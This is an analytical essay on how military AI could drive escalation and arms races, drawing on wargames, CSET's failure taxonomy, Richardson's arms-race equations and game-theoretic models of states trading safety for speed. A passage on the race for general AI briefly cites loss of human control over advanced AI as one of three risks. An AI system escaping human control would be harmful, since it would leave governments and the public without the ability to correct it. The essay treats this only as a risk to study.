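A separate set of games, run in early 2023 for CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, tested whether a rival's use of AI makes leaders more aggressive. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national-security experience, managed a crisis between two invented nuclear powers. Some knew how advanced the rival's AI was and others did not. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, and the two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference. Both groups looked for ways to calm the crisis, and those who knew less about the rival's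 AI used diplomacy more.

With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed a moderate effect. The rival's attacks were also deliberate, so the games did not test whether players would misread a malfunction. Still, the result counts against the idea that leaders will rush to respond merely because the other side has AI.

### How technical failures combine with pressure

A malfunction can cause a crisis without harming anyone. The CSET policy brief *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* examines how failures in AI systems that influence decisions could combine with strategic pressure and human error, and describes three kinds of escalation.

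Accidental escalation could begin when an armed force uses AI in an attack, or interferes with an enemy's AI, and causes failures well beyond the target. For example, a cyber unit might try to confuse one radar but disable a whole region's air defences. The enemy could reasonably conclude that bombers were coming.

Inadvertent escalation begins when leaders act deliberately but misjudge the effect. Suppose a government's badly trained model labels a rival's annual military exercise as preparation for war. The government moves troops to the border as a precaution, and the rival treats the move as a threat. Everyone involved has acted sensibly on incorrect information.

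A government may escalate deliberately if it discovers that someone has tampered with its systems. If a navy finds hostile code in the software that guides its missiles, it may not know how many of the missiles will still work next week. In peacetime it would take the software offline and check it, but if war seemed close, its leaders might decide to use the missiles while they could.

CSET identifies a dilemma behind all three. Leaders want AI because it reduces their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy's intentions, but relying on it adds uncertainty about whether the AI has failed. CSET recommends using AI for narrow questions and leaving people to interpret an adversary's intent. For example, software could report that a drone had crossed the border and estimate its course, while an officer judged whether anyone had sent it there on purpose. The published summary describes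 scenarios but does not give rates, so readers can use it to identify dangers but not to judge which is most likely.

### When two automated systems react to each other

Two systems can also escalate without any malfunction. Defense One (2015) compares this danger to a 2011 price war on Amazon between two booksellers' programs selling the same textbook about flies. One program always set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, while the other set its price slightly below the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, until a copy cost more than $23 million.

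Suppose two navies each use software that sends out 20 per cent more drones than it detects on the other side. If one side starts with 10 drones, the tenth response sends about 62 and the twentieth about 383. Leaders would have almost three weeks to notice this growth if human staff took a day over each response, but ten minutes if software took 30 seconds. If each system instead sent 20 per cent fewer drones than it detected, the numbers would shrink towards zero however fast the software worked.

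Speed therefore matters mainly because it leaves people less time to change a bad rule. Testing may not reveal the problem, because each navy can test its own software but does not know the other side's rule. Real navies would run out of drones, probably long before 383.

In one exploratory wargame for RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also chose more or less autonomous settings to show their resolve. The study concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. CSIS objects that claims about "flash wars", which machines start faster than people can intervene, rest on scenarios and illustrative games rather than tests.

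The term comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in one afternoon. The Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that a fund manager was selling 75,000 futures contracts using a program with no price limit. As prices fell, some high-frequency trading firms' programs withdrew from the market, and prices fell faster. At 2.45 pm, the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buying interest then increased and prices stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

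The cause of the crash is less certain than the comparison with war suggests. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, pointed out that the fund manager accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash and had traded much as they did on the previous three days.

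The comparison with automated trading works best for feedback between programs that act faster than their owners can follow, and less well for the remedy. An exchange can halt all trading at once, but Foreign Policy (2018) notes that battlefields have no such circuit breakers. Exchanges can also cancel mistaken trades, while the sinking of a ship is irreversible. Defense One suggests that a human in the loop could act as a circuit breaker, but that person can stop only their own side's weapons and may hesitate to do so while the other side is still firing.

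In other respects, software is less likely to set off a rapid chain reaction in war than in a market. A trading program can place thousands of orders in a second, whereas a drone takes minutes to reach its target and may carry only one warhead. Governments would also have to let software open fire without human approval. A flash war is therefore most plausible where software acts almost instantly and people have already handed over the decision to act, as may happen in cyber operations and missile defence. Along an ordinary border, a flash war would require governments to delegate much more to software than they have publicly acknowledged.

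### From encounters to escalation

An invented example shows how the four premises combine. Suppose two countries' forces have 200 close encounters a year. A system malfunctions and does harm in 1 per cent of them, or twice a year. The other side misreads 10 per cent of these malfunctions as deliberate, or one every five years. If 5 per cent of those misreadings lead to escalation, there are 200 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.01 escalations a year, or one per century.

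| Case | Harmful malfunctions a year | Share misread | Share of those that escalate | One escalation about every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 10% | 5% | 100 years |
| Half as many malfunctions | 1 | 10% | 5% | 200 years |
| Half as many misreadings | 2 | 5% | 5% | 200 years |
| Encounters, misreadings and escalations all double | 4 | 20% | 10% | 12.5 years |
| Encounters double, but escalation falls by four fifths | 4 | 10% | 1% | 250 years |

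Doubling three of the numbers makes escalation eight times as frequent, although each change looks modest on its own. The chance of at least one escalation within a decade rises from about 10 to 55 per cent.

Halving the number of malfunctions reduces the risk of a crisis as much as halving the share that are misread, because the calculation multiplies the two. A government can therefore choose whichever is easier. If better navigation software would take five years and a hotline could start next month, the hotline is the better first step, provided that both sides answer it.

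The last row shows what might happen if drones replaced crewed aircraft and the restraint in Lin-Greenberg's wargames carried over. States would send out more drones and have more incidents, but escalation would still become rarer. Encounters would have to increase fivefold to cancel the benefit. The wargames covered only the loss of a drone, so the row does not apply to malfunctions that kill people on the other side.

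The calculation treats the numbers as independent, but in practice one can affect another. Suppose the rival also carries out one deliberate probe every five years, in addition to the two accidents a year. About 9 per cent of all incidents are then deliberate. If better software halves the accidents, that share rises to about 17 per cent, and a well-informed government would have good reason to be more suspicious of each incident. If it became proportionally more likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate act, most of the benefit of the better software would be lost. The software's owner could prevent this by explaining accidents quickly and convincingly.

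In a crisis, the rates of encounters, misreadings and escalation would also rise together. If, in one tense month, encounters ran at twice the normal rate, the other side misread half of all malfunctions, and half of those misreadings escalated, that month alone would carry about an 8 per cent chance of escalation, as much as eight ordinary years. An armed force that withdrew its least predictable systems for that month might reduce the risk more than years of small improvements would.

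Past incidents are little help in choosing realistic figures. Even if half of all serious incidents led to fighting, four in a row would end peacefully one time in 16, so the cases of 1979, 1983, 2019 and 2022 are weak evidence by themselves. Armed forces have had many other accidents and false alarms without going to war, which suggests that the true rate is far below half. But people made the decisions in nearly all of those incidents, often after hours or days of thought, and the rate could be different at a border where software responds within seconds.

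## How arms races work and how one feeds another

The number of drones two rivals send to a disputed border depends on how many they own, and each side buys drones partly in response to the other's purchases. This can turn into an arms race, in which rival states build up their militaries rapidly, each reacting largely to what the other does. Races can also spread, because a state that arms against one rival may alarm another.

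### Arms races, security dilemmas and modernisation

Suppose a navy replaces its 30-year-old frigates because the hulls are rusting. This is ordinary modernisation, because the navy would replace them even if a rival scrapped its fleet. Now suppose the navy buys anti-ship missiles to protect its coast. A neighbour whose cargo ships pass within range feels less safe and buys more escorts, which worry the first navy. The two states are in a security dilemma, even if both budgets grow slowly. They are in an arms race only if both are building up unusually fast and each is mainly responding to the other.

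In a 1979 article, the political scientist Michael Wallace quantified what counts as unusually fast growth in military spending. Military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in arms races they grew by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. At 4.5 per cent a budget takes about 16 years to double, and at 20 per cent it takes less than four. Other scholars use different thresholds or none.

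It is harder to establish why states arm than how fast they do it. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that two states' military budgets can grow together because of pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both states fear a third. Two armies may also buy the same drone simply because it has become cheap.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) draws on the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming can be a state's best choice even when a rival will arm in response. In other situations, he argues, the state does better with restraint or arms control. Making a rival less secure may deter an attack. It does harm if the rival responds and both sides end up no safer, but poorer or facing more dangerous weapons.

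### Whether military AI is an arms race

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that "a global arms race is virtually inevitable" if any major power pushes ahead with AI weapons. Officials who want more military AI have since used the same phrase to ask for money.

Scharre argues that there is no AI arms race, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Its largest benefits to a country may come from civilian productivity. He also argues that military spending on AI is too low to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. In a later podcast interview, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition", which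 depends on whose armed forces can change their habits to use the technology.

According to an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, the leading AI companies are driven by profit and are not building weapons. That point is weaker now that several of them supply models for classified military networks. The article also warns that anyone can support almost any story about who is ahead by choosing the right statistics.

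The argument from spending also has a weakness, because Wallace's test uses total military spending and software is a small part of that. If AI accounts for 1 per cent of a budget and doubles three years in a row while everything else stays the same, AI spending grows eightfold, but total spending grows by only about 2.3 per cent a year, far below Wallace's threshold. The test also needs reliable figures from both sides, and China's budget is opaque.

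Scharre thinks the competition is dangerous. If one side's machines decide faster than people can, the other side may feel it has to automate too, even if the machines decide badly. This resembles what biologists call an arms race, in which foxes and rabbits both become faster over many generations and neither gains a lasting advantage. The two sides need not improve the same thing. Smith gives the historical example of castle design and siege equipment, and the contest between drones and jammers in Ukraine is a modern one. Analysts can learn very little about such a race from budgets.

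On the public evidence, "security dilemma" describes military AI as a whole better than "arms race" does. Some parts of the competition are closer to a race, most clearly the contest between drones and jammers, although that is happening in a war rather than a peacetime build-up.

### How often arms races end in war

The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began the statistical study of arms races. He noted that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected they had overlooked other arms races.

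Wallace's 1979 article reported that disputes between states became wars much more often when they followed an arms race than when they did not. Critics objected that nobody could reproduce his index of arms races. He had also split the two world wars into many separate pairs of countries, and these pairs accounted for most of the wars in his table. Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with a different measure and found almost no connection between arms races and war.

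| Study | Wars among disputes after an arms race | Wars among other disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's percentages differ by a factor of two, but they rest on very few cases. Three of his 13 disputes became wars, and about two would have if arms races made no difference.

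Sample then applied Diehl's measure and another by Michael Horn, also a critic of Wallace, to several sets of disputes. Every combination showed a statistically significant connection between arming and war, and leaving out the disputed world war pairs made little difference. The row in the table uses Diehl's measure. Disputes that followed a build-up were about three times as likely as other disputes to become wars, but nearly three quarters of them did not.

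A connection between arms races and wars does not show that the arms caused the wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. It would be spurious if hostility between two states led them both to arm and to fight. Later work by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that arms races are most dangerous between established rivals, which the United States and China are. However, Sample's later work suggests that nuclear weapons, which both countries have, may reduce the danger.

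All the studies in the table also start from disputes that have already broken out, so they leave out any case where a build-up deterred a rival from starting one. They therefore can't settle whether fast armament keeps the peace.

Losing an arms race can be dangerous. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes how Hitler accepted in 1939 that Germany's position would worsen with time, because its rivals had greater resources and more spare industrial capacity. He chose to risk a general war by attacking Poland. People who favour fast armament can fairly answer that Britain and France had started rearming too late. On either reading, the risk of war rose when one side expected its position to get worse, and with AI a government may expect that on very little evidence.

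### Richardson's equation

Richardson described an arms race with a pair of equations, one for each state. The first is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

In this equation, x is the first state's level of arms, y is its rival's, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The term ky is the state's reaction to its rival. If k is 0.8, each unit of arms the rival owns adds 0.8 to the rate. The term ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows the build-up as the state's own arms become a burden. The last term, g, is grievance, meaning hostility or ambition that does not depend on the rival's arms, such as a claim to a lost province. The rival's equation has the same form.

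Suppose k = 0.8, a = 1 and g = 1 for both states. If neither has any arms, each starts building at a rate of 1. When both have 4 units, the rate is 0.8 × 4 − 4 + 1 = 0.2, so they are still building, but slowly. At 5 units each, the rate is zero and they stop. Above 5, fatigue outweighs the other two terms and both cut back.

The level at which the rivals settle depends heavily on k. If k rises to 0.9, they settle at 10 each, and at 0.95 they settle at 20. If k reaches 1, fatigue never grows enough to stop the build-up. Grievance has a milder effect. Halving g for both states halves the level at which they settle, but raising g cannot turn a race that settles into one that continues without limit.

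### Joining two races

With two such pairs, A and B are rivals, as are C and D, and all four settle at 5. A and C then begin to react to each other as well, with a strength of 0.2, a quarter of that in the original rivalries.

B still reacts only to A, so it settles at B = 0.8A + 1. A now reacts to both B and C. Because the pairs are identical, C equals A at the settling point, so A = 0.8 × (0.8A + 1) + 0.2A + 1, or 0.16A = 1.8. A and C therefore settle at 11.25, and B and D at 10.

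B and D have doubled their arms, though neither has a quarrel outside its own pair. A bought more because of C, B responded to A, and A responded to B in turn. The same happened in the other pair.

| Strength of the link between A and C | A and C settle at | B and D settle at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 11.25 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.36 or more | no settling point | no settling point |

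A shock to one state also affects the state at the other end of the chain. Suppose the link is 0.2 and D's grievance doubles from 1 to 2, perhaps because a new government revives an old border claim. B's arms then rise from 10 to about 11.4, even though B does not react directly to D.

The effect is much smaller if only one of the linked states reacts. If A watches C but C ignores A, C and D stay at 5, while A and B settle at about 7.8 and 7.2. However strong this one-way link is, both pairs settle. The danger of a runaway race comes from loops, in which each state's purchases eventually lead others to buy arms that threaten it.

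All these figures are illustrative, and the model has serious limits. It does not specify what x measures. Smith notes that researchers have used budgets, warheads and even hostility, and that they can keep changing the measure until they find the result they expected. Most surveys find only limited evidence that stable equations of this kind describe military spending. India and Pakistan were one of the better-supported cases, but the pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, around when both became nuclear powers. Military AI would be even harder to measure than military spending.

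Richardson met the same difficulty in September 1938, when he extended the model to ten countries. He used British radio and the Glasgow Herald to judge how strongly each country had reacted to the others in 1935, and admitted that this was partly art. He also said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", though real leaders can stop to think. The model does not include any decision to go to war, so a runaway race in it could end in bankruptcy or a treaty. It helps us see what a link between two races could do, but we can't use it to tell how strong any real link is.

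### Chains of rivals

The clearest chain of real rivals runs from the United States through China and India to Pakistan. China began its nuclear programme in the 1950s, partly in response to American nuclear threats, and tested its first weapon in 1964. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. When it tested weapons in May 1998, its prime minister cited China as a reason in a letter to President Clinton. Pakistan tested its own weapons later that month.

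AI could set off the same chain of reactions. A Chinese drone fleet meant to keep American ships away from Taiwan might worry India, which has a disputed border with China, and India's response would worry Pakistan. Many weapons are too specialised to have this effect. An anti-ship missile, for example, doesn't threaten a brigade in the Himalayas. Software is easier to adapt. A model that recognises ships can't find trucks in the mountains, but the same engineers and computers can train one that can.

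This chain is mostly one-way. Pakistan reacts to India, but the United States has little reason to react to Pakistan. In Richardson's model, such a chain would raise arms levels in South Asia without causing a runaway race.

Outside support could cause a regional arms race to feed back into competition between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that India and Pakistan now have great-power patrons on opposing sides for the first time. The United States and its partners back India, and China backs Pakistan. If one patron supplied targeting software to the country it backs, the other patron would have a reason to respond, both in South Asia and in its own forces. But patrons can also restrain the countries they back, and India and Pakistan both buy weapons for many reasons besides their rivalry.

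A chain of arms races is also harder to stop than a single race. For example, India could not safely promise Pakistan to limit its drones if China made no such promise to India. Zagare's *Multilateral Arms Races* models the problem as a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by arming whatever the others do, yet all three end up worse off than if none had armed. Zagare finds that a pause can still be rational for all three, particularly if some of them would gain by acting together.

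Nuclear history is good evidence that races can spread along this chain. The evidence is much weaker for military AI, because nobody outside these governments knows how much one country's AI purchases respond to another's.

### From AI competition to nuclear build-ups

If a state fears that AI will expose its hidden missiles, the simplest response is to build more of them. Suppose a government wants ten launchers to survive an attack. If the attacker could destroy 90 per cent, the government needs 100 launchers. If better tracking raises that share to 97 per cent, it needs about 333. Its rival sees more than 200 extra launchers and can't be sure they are only for retaliation.

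When one state builds up its forces, other nuclear powers see it too, and the build-up can affect a pair of older rivals. In 2023, for example, a commission set up by the US Congress recommended sizing American nuclear forces for possible aggression by Russia and China together. The commission was concerned about the growth of China's arsenal, not about AI.

How much AI contributes is uncertain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that analysts still disagree about whether AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. They cite James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even an AI far more capable than people.

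A state that feels threatened may find quieter submarines or decoys cheaper than extra missiles, and less alarming to its rivals. AI and nuclear weapons also compete for the same money, so a government that spends heavily on drones may have to delay a missile. Even China's nuclear build-up has older causes than AI, and there is no clear public case of a state enlarging its nuclear arsenal mainly because of a rival's AI.

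### Regional wars as testing grounds

Wars that involve smaller states can speed up competition between great powers by showing which weapons work. Kempkey and colleagues study this effect as part of asking whether conflicts such as civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's war against a smaller state deserve more attention as a source of catastrophe. Most research on AI and war concerns fighting between great powers.

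They first draw a causal model of each route from a smaller conflict to a catastrophe. Where the evidence allows, they break the route into factors and multiply them. They then use published research and historical cases to judge whether AI will raise or lower each factor. One model follows a single conflict step by step. It multiplies the frequency of such conflicts by the probabilities that great powers join on opposite sides, that the conflict then escalates, and that attempts to calm it fail.

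Their second model, which covers arms races, estimates the rate of great-power wars by multiplying the normal rate of great-power crises by the share that become wars and by an "instability effect". An effect of 1.0 means that smaller conflicts make no difference. If the chance of a great-power war were otherwise 1 per cent a year, an effect of 1.2 would raise it to 1.2 per cent.

Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate the size of this effect, only its direction. They express their judgements in words, with reference to a scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "likely" means roughly 55 to 75 per cent. "Somewhat likely", a phrase they often use, is not one of the scale's standard terms. Their confidence varies a great deal along the route:

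- It is "close to certain" that these wars speed up the development and spread of military AI.
- It is "likely" that arms-race dynamics will intensify as a result.
- A higher chance of great-power war is "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

The first judgement has the best evidence. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry Nvidia computing modules that recognise targets at the end of the flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran learns from how its designs perform in Ukraine and passes improved versions to armed groups in the Middle East. Great powers also copy other countries' weapons. CNN reported in December 2025 that the United States had set up a drone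 squadron in the Middle East after reverse-engineering an Iranian attack drone.

It is less certain that copying leads to racing. Armed forces have always learned from other people's wars, and some would have bought drones anyway as prices fell. Kempkey and colleagues accept that much of the current investment may be parallel modernisation. They cite a 2026 RAND assessment that cheap uncrewed systems could favour countries able to produce them in very large numbers. If leaders believe this, they have a reason to try to outproduce their rivals. But leaders may also have learned from the war in Ukraine that drones favour defenders, which would make an attack less tempting even if everyone bought more drones.

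The Cold War is somewhat reassuring about the last step, since none of its dozens of proxy conflicts became a direct war between the superpowers. But the risk was not necessarily tiny. If there were 50 such conflicts and each had a 5 per cent chance of causing a superpower war, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of a superpower war to direct communication, decision times measured in hours and a shared understanding of nuclear limits, and they doubt that all of these would survive in faster wars.

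They reach similar conclusions about terrorism, and think smaller wars probably increase its expected harm. They treat loss of control over advanced AI as a subject for further research. Because they never estimate the risk of great-power war itself, they can't show how the two kinds of conflict compare. But they make a reasonable case that researchers should not assume the gap is large.

### The race for general AI

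American and Chinese companies are also competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the two governments to build AGI, and then superintelligence far beyond human ability, would carry three risks: a state could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the AI. Competition could make loss of control more likely by leaving less time and money for safety.

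An AI race could raise the risk of war in several ways. By speeding up military AI, it would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and make the balance of power harder to judge. It could also make one government fear that its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage, and states have started preventive wars over such fears. Taiwan, whose status China disputes, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, which gives states another reason to fight over it.

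Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power.

The link from general AI to military AI is easier to document than the risk of war. Both the Pentagon and Chinese researchers already use commercial language models for military work. When a company improves its general model, its military customers can benefit without starting a weapons programme, though slowly, because they first have to connect the model to classified systems and train officers to use it. If Scharre is right about adoption, a country may have the best AI laboratory without having the best-equipped army.

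Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing towards superintelligence. They see no secrecy like that of the early nuclear race, and no public statements or behaviour that clearly show such an aim. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created almost all of the narrative that China is racing. Even American policy is inconsistent. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but the government later allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

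This evidence mostly covers what China says and does in public. The best argument for the other side is that a state that wanted to win such a race might keep quiet about it. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a clear lead, partly so that it could slow down for safety at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety.

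In Richardson's equation, y is the rival's real level of arms, but a government can respond only to what it believes that level to be. American restraint could leave the United States at a disadvantage if China is racing in secret. But if China has no such programme, American preparations against one could lead China to start it, and American leaders would then take it as proof that they had been right to prepare.

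## Why competing states cut safety, and when safer systems add risk

Richardson's equations track how much each state arms, but not how carefully it tests its weapons. A navy that expects its rival to have an autonomous patrol boat next year can get its own sooner by skipping the winter sea trials, but that boat is then more likely to fire on a trawler in fog. This is the safety-performance trade-off, the choice between making a system safer and making it more capable or ready sooner. Competition can push both sides towards the unsafe choice even if each would prefer that both were careful.

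### A model of the trade-off

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state has a research capability x, which reflects factors such as its wealth and military budget, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is x − s.

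The winner deploys the technology. It works safely with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms both states equally. A safety level of 0.8 therefore means a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − η, where η (eta) is enmity, or how much a state loses if its rival wins. At η = 0.1 the two are almost allies, while at η = 1 each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

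The better performer usually wins, but luck also matters. With k for performance, the first state's chance of winning is:

P₁ = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here m is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in capability raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each state has a 50 per cent chance of winning regardless of capability. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 69 per cent chance of winning at m = 4 and a 98 per cent chance at m = 20. Each state picks the safety level that maximises its expected payoff, which for the first state is s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂.

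When m = 4 and η = 1, two equally capable states that know they are equal each have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5 if both choose full safety. If one lowers its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 69 per cent and its expected payoff rises to 0.8 × 0.69, or about 0.55. The other state's expected payoff falls to 0.31, so it has a reason to cut safety too.

They stop cutting when the extra chance of winning no longer makes up for the extra chance of disaster. At that point, a small increase in safety has a benefit and a cost of the same size:

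- **Benefit:** the state wins half the time, so each unit of added safety is worth 1/2.
- **Cost:** each unit of added safety lowers the chance of winning by m/4, the slope of the formula when the chances are even. Losing instead of winning costs the state ηs, the difference between its own safe win and its rival's.

Setting 1/2 equal to (m/4) × ηs gives s = 2/(mη). Safety can't exceed 1, so s = min(1, 2/(mη)). This is a special case of the model, which also covers unequal states and states that don't know each other's capability.

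With m = 4 and η = 0.5, both states choose full safety and the disaster risk is zero. If η rises to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. Each state's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if neither had cut safety.

| Disaster risk | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| m = 4 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| m = 8 | 0 | 50% | 75% |
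| m = 16 | 50% | 75% | 88% |

Because the formula multiplies enmity by decisiveness, even mild rivals take large risks if they think a tiny lead will settle the race. The risk depends more on this belief than on whether it is true, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may raise the risk unnecessarily.

The basic model counts only the winner's safety, which suits a race for the first bomb better than a competition in which both armies field drones. If both states' safety counts equally, the same calculation at m = 4 and η = 1 gives a safety level of 0.25 and a risk of 75 per cent. Each state is less cautious because its own caution now protects it only half as much.

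### When revealing capabilities helps

Governments rarely know exactly how capable their rivals are. If they learn that the gap is wide, the weaker state gains little by cutting safety, and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. But they may instead learn that they are nearly level, in which case a small cut in safety could decide the race.

The second effect is clearest when decisiveness is extremely high. The leader's safety level then approaches the capability gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, a gap of 0.9 gives full safety, a gap of 0.45 gives a 50 per cent risk, and a gap of 0.09 gives a 90 per cent risk.

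Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state that knows it is weak, but not how strong its rival is, may take risks with safety and then win. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated competition with secret and with publicly known capabilities, using η = 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44. Public knowledge was safer than secrecy when m was below about 6 and riskier when m was above that.

Two Cold War cases illustrate how information about a rival's capabilities can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate figures might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik,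 the first satellite, sped up a race by showing Washington that its rival was ahead but within reach. The United States hurried to launch its own satellite, failing in December 1957 before succeeding in January 1958. These cases illustrate the two effects but do not test them. The missile case also concerns how many weapons a state built, and offers little evidence about how safe each one was.

Nobody has measured m for military AI, and the threshold of 6 depends on the model's invented scale. Still, rivals can copy software, and armies need years to learn to use it, so a small lead in AI is probably less decisive than a lead in building the first atomic bombs was. If so, openness about capabilities is more likely to reduce risk than to raise it.

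### How safer technology can raise the risk

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a technology has become safer. Suppose a state would gain 3 from deploying an autonomous air-defence system and lose 100 if the system caused a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5, so the state does not deploy it and the actual risk is zero. If engineers reduce the chance to 2 per cent, the expected loss falls to 2, which is less than the gain, so the state deploys the system and the actual risk rises from zero to 2 per cent.

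| Risk if deployed | Expected gain or loss | Decision | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2 | Hold back | 0 |
| 4% | −1 | Hold back | 0 |
| 2% | +1 | Deploy | 2% |
| 1% | +2 | Deploy | 1% |
| 0.5% | +2.5 | Deploy | 0.5% |

The turning point is a 3 per cent chance of disaster. Once the state has deployed the system, every further safety improvement lowers the actual risk, which returns to zero only if the system becomes perfectly safe. Deployment at a 2 per cent risk makes sense for the state, which expects to gain 1. But a neighbour that gains nothing from the system and would also lose 100 in the disaster expects to lose 2.

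*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines how making a technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster when rival states compete. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. At each stage, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. In one example with low enmity, both states always deployed their most powerful version if each attempt carried a disaster risk below about 17 per cent. Between roughly 17 and 20 per cent, the state that was behind waited, and above 20 per cent the leader waited too. Reducing the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because both states would deploy instead of waiting. Reducing it further would lower the overall risk, because both states would already be deploying their most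 powerful versions.

Safety work is less likely to backfire between bitter enemies. If holding back also meant losing 4 to a rival, the state in the table would effectively gain 7 by deploying, so it would already deploy at a 5 per cent risk. Cutting that risk to 2 per cent would make everyone safer. Safety work is more likely to backfire between moderate rivals that are still holding back a dangerous system. Stafford and colleagues suggest this could happen with fully autonomous weapons, because partial improvements may persuade governments that the weapons are safe enough while substantial risks remain.

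This reasoning assumes that governments know the risk fairly well. A government that mistakes a 5 per cent risk for 2 per cent will deploy anyway, so better engineering will reduce the danger from the start. Such mistakes may be common, because armed forces know little about their own error rates. Because of risk compensation, it is worth asking what a government will do with a safer system, but the effect is a poor reason to leave the system unsafe.

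### The capable laggard

A state somewhat behind its rival can be more dangerous than one level with it. In one set of runs by Stafford and colleagues, a state that deployed the best version it could build had an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster at each attempt. A state one step further along in development could deploy an equally capable version at a 1 per cent risk, because it understood the technology better.

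The state that is behind accepts the 11 per cent risk of disaster if two conditions hold: enmity is high, so losing would be very bad for it, and its existing technology has a reasonable chance of working. If that technology has almost no chance of working, the state waits, because competing would only add the risk of disaster. If the state catches up, it can compete at a 1 per cent risk instead.

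Automated nuclear launch is a possible example, since it may tempt states that fear losing their second-strike forces. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. A state that is falling behind may prefer software it knows is poor to losing its ability to retaliate.

The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues seems to contradict this, because its most dangerous races are the closest ones when information is public. The results differ mainly because each state in that model chooses its safety level once, whereas Stafford and colleagues let states wait and learn, so two equal rivals can both hold out for a safer version. A long competition in military software is probably closer to the Stafford model, and a crisis in which both sides are rushing a weapon into service is closer to the Emery-Xu model.

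If other countries help the weaker state catch up, they could make it more dangerous by turning a state that is hopelessly behind into a capable one. Reducing enmity is a safer aim, because lower enmity never raises the lowest disaster risk the model allows.

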